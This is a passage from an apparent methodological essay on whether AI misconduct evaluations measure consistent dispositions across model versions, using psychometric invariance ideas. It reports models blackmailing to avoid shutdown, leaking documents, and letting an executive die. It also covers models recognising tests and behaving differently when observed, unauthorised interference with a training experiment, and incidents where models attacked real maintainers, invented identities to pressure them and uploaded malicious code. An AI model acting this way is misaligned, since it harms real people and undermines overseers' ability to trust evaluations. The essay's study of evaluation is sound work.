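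*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) measured how well four models followed banking-conduct rules with five harnesses, which is closer to the conduct that goal-relevant tests examine. The average compliance rates were similar, from 87.3% to 92.1%. But one Qwen model ranked first of the four when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and last when it could reach the rules only by searching for them (82.1%). The evidence that harness effects differ between models is suggestive (p = 0.07). The model may also have scored low because it didn't find some of the rules, even if it was willing to follow them.

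### Evidence from tests of goals

Bias, sycophancy and refusals are only proxies for the dispositions that matter most, and Gringras did not test scheming or deception. The gap between multiple-choice and open-ended answers may not arise in tests of scheming and deception, since many of them already use open-ended scenarios.

The two kinds of evidence agree most closely about instructions. In the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, instructions to act independently or to consult people strongly affected misconduct, so a scaffold whose standard prompt contains such a line could change the misconduct rate, much as the critic's wording changed bias scores. Both kinds of evidence also point to measurement errors. In *Narration-of-Thought*, a length limit probably cut off refusals, and in Gringras's study, 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers under map-reduce were unreadable. Opus's loss on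 those questions is 14.7 points if the unreadable answers count as unsafe and 10.7 if they are excluded.

The evidence on splitting a task is less direct. An explicit long-term goal drove much of the scheming in the study by Ruan and colleagues. If a scaffold left that goal out of some calls, the measured rate of scheming might fall, just as TruthfulQA scores fell when workers did not receive the answer options. The study did not vary the scaffold, so it cannot confirm this. Splitting could also raise the rate, since a worker may not recognise its part of a harmful task as harmful. Llama 4 refused 94.4% of unsafe requests in direct use and 83.2% under map-reduce. An evaluator who moves a scheming test to a scaffold that splits tasks therefore cannot assume even whether the measured rate will rise or fall.

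## Model versions and recognition of the test

A developer who compares a new model with its predecessor is testing two different respondents, even if the test stays the same. The nearest case in psychology is testing the same people twice. Psychometricians then check for invariance over time, which means that each item keeps its loading and intercept from one occasion to the next. If this holds, a change in the average score reflects a change in θ.

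A test can lose measurement invariance while its text stays the same, because people come to understand the questions differently. Health researchers call this response shift. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) described how patients may change the standard by which they judge their health, the importance they give to its different parts, or what they take "health" to mean. Oort (2005) matched each change to a part of the factor model. A changed standard shifts an item's intercept, changed priorities shift the loadings, and a changed meaning affects which items group together.

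Suppose a patient rates her tiredness as 6 out of 10 both before and after treatment. A nurse then asks her to rate her pre-treatment tiredness again, and she gives it a 4, because she now knows from the treatment what severe tiredness is like. By her present standard, her tiredness has risen by two points, although her original ratings were the same. Researchers use such retrospective questions to estimate the change in standard, but a poor memory of the first occasion could produce the same difference.

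AI evaluators can rerun the old model on the current version of the test, provided its developer still makes it available, so that both models face the same test and scorer. But the two models may still understand the scenario differently. If the old model treats the fictional company as a workplace and the new one treats it as an exam, the test measures different things in each model, even though the emails are the same.

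### Explanations for a lower score

A newer model may have a lower misconduct rate for at least five reasons, and several can apply at once.

| Explanation | What changes | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker disposition | θ | See whether rates also fall in scenarios that look quite different |
| Training on the published test | Intercepts of familiar scenarios | Write new scenarios after the training has ended |
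| Test recognition | Intercepts of scenarios that look like tests | Add or remove signs of testing |
| Changed scorer | Intercepts of all scenarios | Score the old and new transcripts with one scorer |
| Changed ability | Intercepts or loadings | Tell the model to perform the act and see whether it can |

Greater ability can raise or lower a model's rate of misconduct, since a weak model may fail to carry out the misconduct and a strong one may find an honest way to reach the same goal. Training on a published test can be legitimate. Anthropic's training on scenarios built like the blackmail test may well have improved its models' behaviour elsewhere, but it made the blackmail test weaker evidence of that improvement.

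### From Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.7

A 2026 follow-up to *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, by the same team, tested 22 models from nine developers. It used the blackmail scenario, one in which the agent can leak confidential documents, and one in which it can let an executive die by calling off an emergency response. Each model ran under up to five system prompts: the usual one, and versions that added a safety instruction, permissive lines, a statement that a compliance team would review the agent's actions, or a statement that no human would. Each combination had 100 runs, which GPT-4o classified.

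In the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 0% under every prompt they received, and GPT-5.4 scored at most 1%. The original study had reported 96% for Claude Opus 4, and GPT-4.1 scored 91% in the new tests. From this contrast, the researchers concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI had largely solved the problem.

The figure for Opus 4 comes from different software and a different scorer. Results for GPT-4.1 suggest how much such details matter. It blackmailed in 80% of runs in the original study, 91% here, and about 70% in Thomson's investigation of the same scenario, and the odds at the highest rate are more than four times those at the lowest. But the fall from 91% for GPT-4.1 to 1% for GPT-5.4 cuts the odds by a factor of about 1,000 within a single set-up, so changes in software and scoring cannot plausibly explain it.

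Test recognition is much harder to rule out. Sonnet 4.6 named the blackmail scenario as a test in every run, under all five prompts. It also explained why avoiding shutdown would not justify blackmail, and the researchers took such explanations as a sign that the newer models had learned a principle instead of a specific refusal. Test recognition and a learned principle may both have influenced its behaviour. If Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the test in only half of its runs, evaluators could have compared the two halves. Because it recognised the test every time, they have no runs from which to estimate what it would do in a situation it took to be real. There is even less evidence on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, because OpenAI does not show their reasoning to outside users.

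### Safety instructions and the DeepSeek models

The same tests included four DeepSeek models, whose blackmail rates were high enough to compare. The safety instruction told the agent not to jeopardise human safety.

| | Usual prompt | With safety instruction | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% | +2 | +0.10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% | −21 | −1.76 |
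| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% | −85 | −5.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% | −35 | −4.02 |

V3.2 and V4 Flash differ by one point without the safety instruction and by 63 points with it. An evaluator who used only one of these prompts would report either no change or a large improvement, depending on the prompt.

A single disposition to blackmail does not explain these results. From Chat to V3.2, the log-odds rose by 1.81 under the usual prompt and hardly changed under the safety prompt. From V3.2 to V4 Flash, they hardly changed under the usual prompt and fell by 3.19 under the safety prompt. If the two prompts were items measuring one θ, the first comparison would imply a loading of about zero for the safety prompt, and the second would imply the same for the usual prompt. A more natural explanation, and roughly the one the researchers give, is that the models differ both in their default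 behaviour and in how far they follow instructions. A form of response shift is also possible. V4 Flash may treat blackmail as a danger to human safety, while DeepSeek Chat may apply the phrase only to physical danger.

Whether the instruction affected blackmail least depends on the scale. The researchers wrote that it greatly reduced leaking by V4 Pro (from 54% to 12%) and its willingness to let the executive die (from 91% to between 10% and 13%), but barely affected blackmail. In log-odds, however, leaking fell least, by about 2.2, compared with at least 4.2 for the emergency and 4.0 for blackmail. The blackmail figure is imprecise because the 99% rate rests on a single run without blackmail. Even if the true rate was at the bottom of its 95% interval, the fall would still be about 2.3.

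*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* has the same problem when it claims that the safety instruction works equally well at every scale. It bases this on relative reductions in blackmail of 46–56% in the small models and 61% in the original study. In log-odds, the rate fell by 0.8 for Gemma 3 12B (from 28% to 15%) and 0.9 for Ministral 8B (from 18% to 8%), but by 3.7 in the original study (from 96% to 37%).

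### Rankings that depend on the scenario

The ranking of the models also differed across the three scenarios. The table gives rates under the usual prompt for some of the models that were tested in all three.

| | Blackmail | Leaking | Letting someone die |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 54% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 97% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 78% | 85% |
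| Ministral 8B | 18% | 98% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 49% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

V4 Pro blackmailed most often but leaked less than four of the others. Ministral leaked more than Gemma but let someone die far less often. If every scenario measured the same disposition, and a higher θ always meant more misconduct, one model could not score clearly higher than another in one scenario and clearly lower in the next. The models must therefore differ in more than one respect, although some of those differences may be in ability or in how they interpret a particular set of emails. Each scenario also had its own tools and classifier.

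A developer comparing versions may therefore learn little about progress on leaking from progress on blackmail. Qwen 2.5 7B shows the risk of relying on one scenario. The researchers first attributed its blackmail score of zero to a lack of ability, but it leaked documents in about half of its runs.

### What a score of zero can conceal

A model that never misbehaves in 100 runs may have a true rate of nearly 3% (a log-odds of about −3.5) or of one in a million (−13.8). The fall from 96% to zero is therefore at least 6.7 in log-odds, but the data put no upper limit on it. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored zero, so we cannot tell from the scores which is less inclined to blackmail or by how much, a problem psychometricians call a floor effect.

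A score that never varies also gives no information about an item's loading. The researchers described the Claude and GPT models as immune because even the permissive lines did not raise their scores. In Ministral 8B, those lines raised the log-odds of blackmail by 2.3. If they had the same effect on a model whose log-odds started at −7.5, its true rate would rise nearly tenfold, from about 0.06% to 0.5%, but it would still be more likely than not to score zero in 100 runs under each prompt. With this sample size, researchers can't tell whether a model is immune to the wording or just has a very low starting rate.

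Evaluators can avoid a floor effect by finding situations in which the models do misbehave. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch and colleagues gave models a scenario in which an agent objects to an AI training experiment and has the access needed to interfere with it. Opus 4.6 intervened without authorisation in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.7 in two, a difference too large to attribute to chance. However, both models told the team what they had done, so the scenario may measure willingness to overrule people for ethical reasons rather than whatever produces blackmail. The researchers also adjusted the scenario while testing it on certain models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate in another model may only mean that they did not find a version in which it would intervene.

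Another method is to place a model partway through misconduct and test whether it continues. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6. A model that would never start an act may still continue it, so testing for continuation is a different item from testing for initiation, not just an easier version of it.

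### Measuring test recognition

The simplest measure of test recognition is how often a model mentions, in its reasoning or replies, that it may be in a test. Evaluators can also ask the model directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did both with Claude models that had opportunities to sabotage research at a simulated AI company. For the direct questions, they either showed a model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation, or showed it one and asked at the end whether it was a test. The transcripts that were not from evaluations came from the institute's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

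A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned testing less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, both without separate reasoning (12.7% of cases versus 26.5%) and with it (17.1% versus 36.3%). But when asked directly, the Opus preview was slightly better than Sonnet at telling some of the tests from real use. A newer model can therefore mention testing less often without being worse at recognising it. GPT-5 never mentioned testing, but the researchers could not see its reasoning.

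Souly and colleagues also distinguished recognition caused by the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, from recognition caused by the task. They built a scaffold that closely imitated Claude Code and ran ordinary tasks from real use through it. The models could hardly tell this simulation from real use. The best model was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were unusually high. Better imitation cannot remove recognition caused by the task. Such recognition may also do less harm, since a model would be suspicious of the same task in real use too.

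None of the models sabotaged anything in these tests. The floor effect therefore also prevents any estimate of whether recognition made a difference.

Researchers can also look for recognition inside a model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to estimate how often its models treated an audit as a test and let that influence a choice. The share was 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how the behaviour changed. The paper uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaving the same way whether or not one believes one is being tested. Evaluation invariance is a property of a model, while measurement invariance is a property of a test, but they are connected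 because rising recognition does not damage a comparison between versions if it does not change what the models do.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

The original blackmail study provides the best-known evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test, a difference of about 2.9 in log-odds.

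If these two rates were fixed, a rise in recognition from 10% to 90% of runs would lower the overall blackmail rate from about 50% to 11%. Even if the model recognised the test in every run, the rate would still be 6.5%, and a model with that rate would have only about a 1 in 800 chance of producing no blackmail in 100 runs. More frequent recognition alone therefore can't explain the later models' zeros. Those models must also blackmail less often when they recognise the test, and perhaps when they don't.

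That argument assumes the model's conclusion affected what it did next. But the experimenters did not assign the conclusions at random, and a model already inclined to behave well may be more likely to remark that the scenario is artificial. Lynch and colleagues found no such split in the research sabotage scenario, where Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible evaluation and in 4 of the other 8. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

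Telling models that they are in a test is closer to an experiment. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, did this with three models in the blackmail scenario. Claude Opus 4's behaviour hardly changed, DeepSeek-R1 blackmailed somewhat less, and Claude Sonnet 4's blackmail rate fell to the same level as when it was told that an audit was very likely. In separate conditions that read like real deployment, stating the probability of an audit, from 0 to 95%, reduced harmful behaviour by 18 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

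The result for Opus 4 is surprising given the earlier split. Its stated conclusions about whether the scenario was a test may have followed from its decision rather than caused it. Or reading in a system prompt that a scenario is a test may not have the same effect as working it out from the details. Being told could also have two opposite effects on a model. It could make the model behave better because its conduct is being checked, or make it more likely to blackmail because the executive does not exist and nobody would be harmed. These effects could cancel out in Opus 4 but not in Sonnet 4.

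### The July 2026 incident and its replay

This ambiguity is especially important in hacking exercises, where the targets are usually artificial and attacking some of them is the task. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving internet access on. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. Mythos 5 had described the people involved as simulated, and the institute could not at first say how far the model believed this.

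Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident to find out. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, corrected its misleading statements that real people were simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They let the model continue from there, while another model generated its tools' replies so that nothing reached the real internet. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification.

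The clarifications did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. Even with all 16 in place, it continued in every run. But when the researchers asked it separately, after about four clarifications it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and fell outside the task. Only a section explicitly telling it not to attack greatly reduced the attacks, to 3 of 25 runs.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked information. They are weaker evidence on whether the clarifications had any effect, because the attack rate was already at its ceiling. A fall from 99.9% to 98% would be a change of about 3 in log-odds, but it would usually not show up in 25 runs.

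The replay also shows that asking a model directly is a poor substitute for observing its behaviour. An evaluator who asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was acceptable would have seen its answers improve as the evidence became clearer, but its actions stayed the same. The gap between answers and actions also depended on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked when they said that doing so would harm a real person. Only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap when the question was whether the maintainer was real.

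Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was a program, although many human developers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Mythos 5 also called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on. Its stated belief thus depended partly on its goal in the task, which is a good reason to distrust any comparison that sorts runs by a model's statements about its situation.

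### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

To see whether the incident was typical, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, two to five times each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party, the main reason given in its reasoning when it did not, and how often it correctly stated that its tools' replies were fabricated.

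| | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so | Called tool replies fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
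| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |

The two zeros probably have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. If GPT-5.5 was limited by ability, the rise from 0% to 32% across the three OpenAI models may reflect growing skill more than a worsening disposition. The rate for Opus 4.8 is also hard to compare with the others, because in 153 of its 200 runs it ran out of room for more text before the exercise ended.

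The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. They were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to say whether the models had become better aligned or better at recognising the test. If Opus 5 never attacked when it recognised the test, and otherwise attacked at Mythos 5's rate of 60%, it would have needed to recognise the test in about 98% of runs to reach an overall attack rate of 1%. That is possible, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, but 98% is a very high rate. A mixture of better alignment and more recognition seems more likely than recognition alone.

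Among the OpenAI models, suspicion and attacks rose together. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its surroundings were fake, which could make an attack seem harmless, whereas the newer Claude models suspected that their behavior was being tested. A single rate of "evaluation awareness" covering both kinds of suspicion would mix a reason for attacking with a reason for holding back. Astra's suspicion does not excuse its attacks, which went beyond its instructions even in a simulation.

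### What Anthropic's replications reproduced

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, separate from the one in the UK tests, in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. In the most serious, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic reran the models from chosen points in three of the incidents and varied the evidence they saw. As in the UK replay, clearer evidence that the situation was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, although it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous.

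Other models responded to different information. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, its attack rate dropped significantly. An internal research model had stopped on its own in the original incident after realising that the internet was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so a single transcript would have given far too favourable an impression of it.

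Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident for use with newer models. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so in about 30%. In the institute's 100 exercises, the corresponding rates were 60% for Mythos 5, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 had by far the highest rate in both, but its odds were about 9 times those of Opus 5 in the simulation and about 150 times in the exercises. The difference between model versions evidently depends a great deal on the scenario and on which acts count.

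The simulation could not reproduce the real target that made the original incident serious. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated. Their 30% rate of harmful actions may therefore overestimate how often they would act this way against a real target. It may also be a fair estimate, since Mythos 5 made the same statement when its environment was real. For this reason, Anthropic is cautious about generalising from these results.

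Anthropic also has evidence for a real improvement that does not depend on the attack rate. It measured biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, with an evaluation it had kept out of training. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of its production models. Adding more alignment exercises to a model's training also reduced biased reasoning on this evaluation. An experiment that changes the training and keeps the test the same is better evidence than a comparison of two releases, which differ in many ways at once. However, the extra exercises may have taught the model to recognise this kind of test, and ruling this out would require measuring recognition separately before and after the training.

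## Whether a comparison requires invariance, and what can be done without it

Few of the comparisons described so far have evidence for scalar invariance, and several have evidence against it. Most psychometricians hold that comparing levels of a trait without invariance is invalid, but a minority see invariance tests only as a way to explore the data.

### The standard argument

The case for requiring invariance is that a researcher who compares levels of a construct needs the difference in scores to reflect only that construct, and invariance ensures this. On an invariant test, a condition can affect scores only through the construct, θ. The usual conclusion is that a comparison without invariance fails.

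*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, a 2025 position paper by Tom Sühr and others, applies this argument to AI. It compares giving a language model a human personality test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor will show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead.

Its worked example is the questionnaire item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the item's loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers. In 100 repeats with GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6%. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human figure describes differences between people and the GPT-4 figure those between runs of one model. If the runs differ mainly through chance, the loading will be low even if GPT-4 has a definite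 level of open-mindedness.

The position paper also questions whether benchmarks are invariant across language models, since developers fine-tune models on different material. The knowledge benchmark MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so extra legal training can raise a model's total score without making it more intelligent. According to the paper, a leaderboard can still usefully rank models if nobody treats the scores as measurements of a trait. But it says rankings tend to carry over to other tests only when the models had the same training data, which is rarely true of commercial models.

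The second premise of the standard argument makes invariance sufficient for a sound comparison, but the conclusion follows only if invariance is also necessary. Some comparisons are sound without it. The biases in different items may cancel, as they did in the Mini-Mental State Examination, or the measurement difference may be too small to explain the result. For example, the difference in blackmail between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 was far larger than the known effects of software and scoring, though test recognition might still explain part of it.

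### Evidence from outside the test

Political scientists have had a similar dispute about international surveys of values. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue that failing an invariance test does not show that people in different countries understand the questions differently. They say much of the failure is an arithmetic result of using scales with fixed ends in countries with very different averages. They also find that failing the test makes no difference to how the scores relate to other variables. By Welzel's standard, set out in the European Values Study's *Measurement Equivalence?*, a measure is equivalent across countries if similar total scores go with similar values of those variables.

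Fitting a straight line to percentages can mislead when misconduct rates are close to zero. Suppose a scenario has a discrimination of 1 in every AI model. When θ rises by 0.1, the misconduct rate rises by 2.5 percentage points in a model that misbehaves in 50% of runs, but by only 0.2 points in a model that misbehaves in 2%. A linear fit would give the scenario a loading about 13 times as high among models near 50% as among models near 2%, although its discrimination is the same in both groups.

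Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered categories already deal with this problem. They are right about the example, where an analysis in log-odds would find the same discrimination in both groups. The critics answer in *Against the Mainstream* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2023) that they are mainly criticizing the mainstream version of the factor method.

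Meuleman and colleagues also object that outside evidence depends on comparability. Suppose evaluators test several AI models in English and Japanese and count the incidents each model causes in real use. In both languages, models with higher scores cause more incidents. If the Japanese scorer adds 10 points to every model's score, the correlation within each language stays the same, but any comparison of levels between the languages is wrong by 10 points. Fischer, Karl and colleagues make this general point against Welzel in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*.

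Applying Welzel's own standard would reveal the error only if the developer detected incidents equally well in both languages. A score of 20% would then go with fewer detected incidents in Japanese than in English. For AI goals, this kind of evidence is also scarce. The questionnaires studied by Jung and colleagues and by Contreras had negative or negligible links with behaviour, and serious misconduct in real use is rare and may go unnoticed.

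### Average effects without invariance

Some psychometricians deny that a valid comparison requires any invariance, even partial or approximate. In a small example of their reasoning, an agent misbehaves in 10% of runs in each of five scenarios, and the evaluator then changes the scaffold.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.0 |
| Scenario 2 | 10% | 11% | 0.1 |
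| Scenario 3 | 10% | 12% | 0.2 |
| Scenario 4 | 10% | 27% | 1.2 |
| Scenario 5 | 10% | 33% | 1.5 |
| Average | 10% | 19% | 0.6 |

The scaffold's effect varies between scenarios, which statisticians call an interaction. Medical researchers report a drug's average effect even when it helps some patients more than others, and the average of 0.6 here is equally well defined. It would change with a different set of scenarios, but that doesn't matter if everyone uses the same set. Removing scenarios 4 and 5 because they behave differently would change what the test measures, so the critics want any removal to be justified by the scenario's content.

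This defence works for claims about the test itself. Misconduct in these five scenarios did rise from 10% to 19%. The claim that the agent's goal became stronger goes beyond the test results, and the critics reply that a "true" difference in θ has no meaning beyond the rule for calculating it from scores. That reply is less convincing for AI goals than for a survey index, because a stronger goal and a permissive scaffold should lead to different behaviour in tasks that involve no misconduct.

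*A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* takes a position between the two camps. It rejects the use of invariance as a "gateway test" before the real analysis, and recommends drawing a diagram of what might make an item behave differently. In the example, an evaluator might notice that the new scaffold drops a warning from the transcript only in scenarios 4 and 5. Restoring the warning would show whether its loss caused the rise. AI evaluators can run this kind of experiment in an afternoon, while survey researchers can seldom run one at all.

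### Dispositions and bundles of habits

Factor models assume that the latent variable causes the answers. In a formative measure, the items define the total, as prices define a cost-of-living index. Welzel regards his values index as formative. In a reply published by Rudnev (2016) as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, he defends what he calls compositional substitutability, meaning that countries can reach equal totals through different mixtures of items. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, points out that the items of such an index need not correlate, so the usual checks of a factor model do not apply. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel and his co-authors never properly justify treating values as formative.

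A propensity to resist shutdown might also be formative. An AI model could have acquired separate habits of repairing scripts that stop its work and of arguing by email, which share only a label. Psychologists have long debated whether human character is also a collection of separate habits. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) recounts experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so.

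The evidence on language models is mixed. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, scored 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, and found that models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. They compare this general factor to general intelligence. But 24 models are too few to estimate the relations among 37 behaviours reliably, and a single judging model scored everything, so a preference for some models' style could raise their scores on every behaviour. The judge's scores correlated 0.84 with people's on 50 scenarios, though the judge and the people seldom identified the same faults. However, models that scored higher on self-preservation, the behaviour closest to shutdown tests, tended to score lower on the general factor.

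Training experiments give more direct evidence about causes. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models to be sycophantic, to invent facts or to be malicious in one subject. The trait then appeared in other subjects, such as health and car maintenance, though malice carried over less strongly. A single cause can therefore produce similar conduct in many settings, but the experiments do not show that misconduct in ordinary models has a single cause.

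Two models with equal misconduct rates may, however, have different underlying problems. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined models that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Obviously wrong examples tended to activate an internal feature linked to sarcasm, while subtly wrong ones tended to activate one linked to understatement. The paper describes its evidence on how these features relate to behaviour as suggestive.

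If a propensity is a bundle of habits, it is natural to measure the misconduct rate in the conditions where people will use the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues for testing models together with their scaffolds, and tested three models, each under four system prompts. With 60 transcripts per model, the study could detect only large effects. Llama 4 Scout rarely asked for clarification, and did so at about the same rate under all four prompts.

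A developer can measure how often an agent misbehaves in its intended conditions without assuming a latent variable or invariance, but the resulting rates are little help in predicting its behavior in new conditions. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 0.1% of customer-service tasks and 1% of coding tasks. If 90% of its work is customer service and the rest is coding, its overall rate is 0.19%. If the work becomes half coding, the developer can calculate a new rate of 0.55%. But if the developer then gives the agent access to the payroll, there is no measured rate for that condition to use in the calculation. If a common disposition affected behavior in both the old tasks and the new ones, the developer could make a forecast, because models that behaved similarly in the old tasks should also behave similarly with payroll access. Otherwise, the developer has to test the agent with payroll access.

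### Few models, many of them related

Researchers developed factor analysis and invariance tests for large samples of unrelated people. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) identifies two obstacles to using these methods on language models. First, it is unclear what population the available models are a sample of. Second, the methods assume that an item has the same loadings for every respondent, which may be false for models with different designs and training.

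The models are also related by descent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models with the same architecture, which turned out to be six original models and their fine-tuned descendants. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) reconstructed known family relationships among 111 open and 45 closed models from their outputs alone. How closely models were related helped predict their benchmark scores, so testing a close relative of a model already in the sample adds little information.

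Statisticians describe the loss with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of respondents and ρ is the average correlation between them. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software packages and estimated that their answers were worth about 1.6 independent ones. That implies a ρ of about 0.52, at which even 100 models would be worth fewer than two. The estimate exaggerates the problem, however, because some of the agreement arose when several models were right about the same package. Five models that never made a mistake would always agree, and the formula would count them as one.

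Rules of thumb from human samples can also fail. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models' simulated survey answers with human data. For ten of the models, the similarity between human and model factor loadings on a questionnaire about engagement at work was no greater than shuffling the items would produce, even when it reached values that normally count as an identical structure.

Comparing two named models avoids much of this difficulty. To find out whether GPT-5.5 blackmails less than GPT-5.4, an evaluator can run each model thousands of times without sampling other models. But repeated runs at one level of θ cannot show how strongly responses to an item depend on θ. Evaluators can try to vary θ with increasingly strong system prompts, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did. This assumes that the prompts change the same θ that differs between models.

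### Partial invariance, alignment and approximate invariance

When full invariance fails, researchers usually use a statistical method that allows some differences. Each method replaces the missing information with an assumption about those differences.

Under partial invariance, which Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén proposed in 1989, the researcher estimates the loadings or intercepts that differ separately for each condition and compares levels of θ using the rest. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, methodologists have suggested that two items with equal loadings and intercepts may be enough. In the five-scenario example, scenarios 1 to 3 all imply a rise in θ of about 0.1. Scenarios 4 and 5 both imply a rise of roughly 1.35, and they also satisfy the two-item rule. The researcher cannot tell from the data which set is sound. With many conditions, a comparison between A and B may also rest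 on different scenarios from a comparison between A and C.

The alignment method, which is unrelated to AI alignment, automates this choice. Asparouhov and Muthén introduced it in 2014. It first fits the factor model with separate loadings and intercepts in every condition, then picks the average and variance of θ in each condition that leave the fewest important differences in the items' loadings and intercepts across conditions. To do this, it minimizes a penalty that grows roughly as the square root of each difference. Two differences of 1 add 2 to the penalty, while a single difference of 2 adds only 1.4, so the method tends to leave a few large differences rather than many small ones.

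Leitgöb and colleagues expect the alignment method to work when fewer than about 20% of the parameters differ, and say that it can sometimes work when half do. Its success depends on whether the true pattern of differences is also the simplest. If a permission raises misconduct in most scenarios, the alignment method, like other methods that assume most items are invariant, would therefore wrongly count the increase as a stronger disposition.

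Muthén and Asparouhov introduced approximate Bayesian invariance in 2012. The method allows every item to differ slightly between conditions. The researcher states in advance how large the differences are likely to be, typically using a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.01, which puts 95% of the differences within about 0.2 of zero. The method suits comparisons with many small differences that cancel out. When a few differences are large, it pulls them towards the average and distorts the others.

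| Method | Assumption about the scenarios | Estimated rise in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every scenario | Differences cancel | 0.6 |
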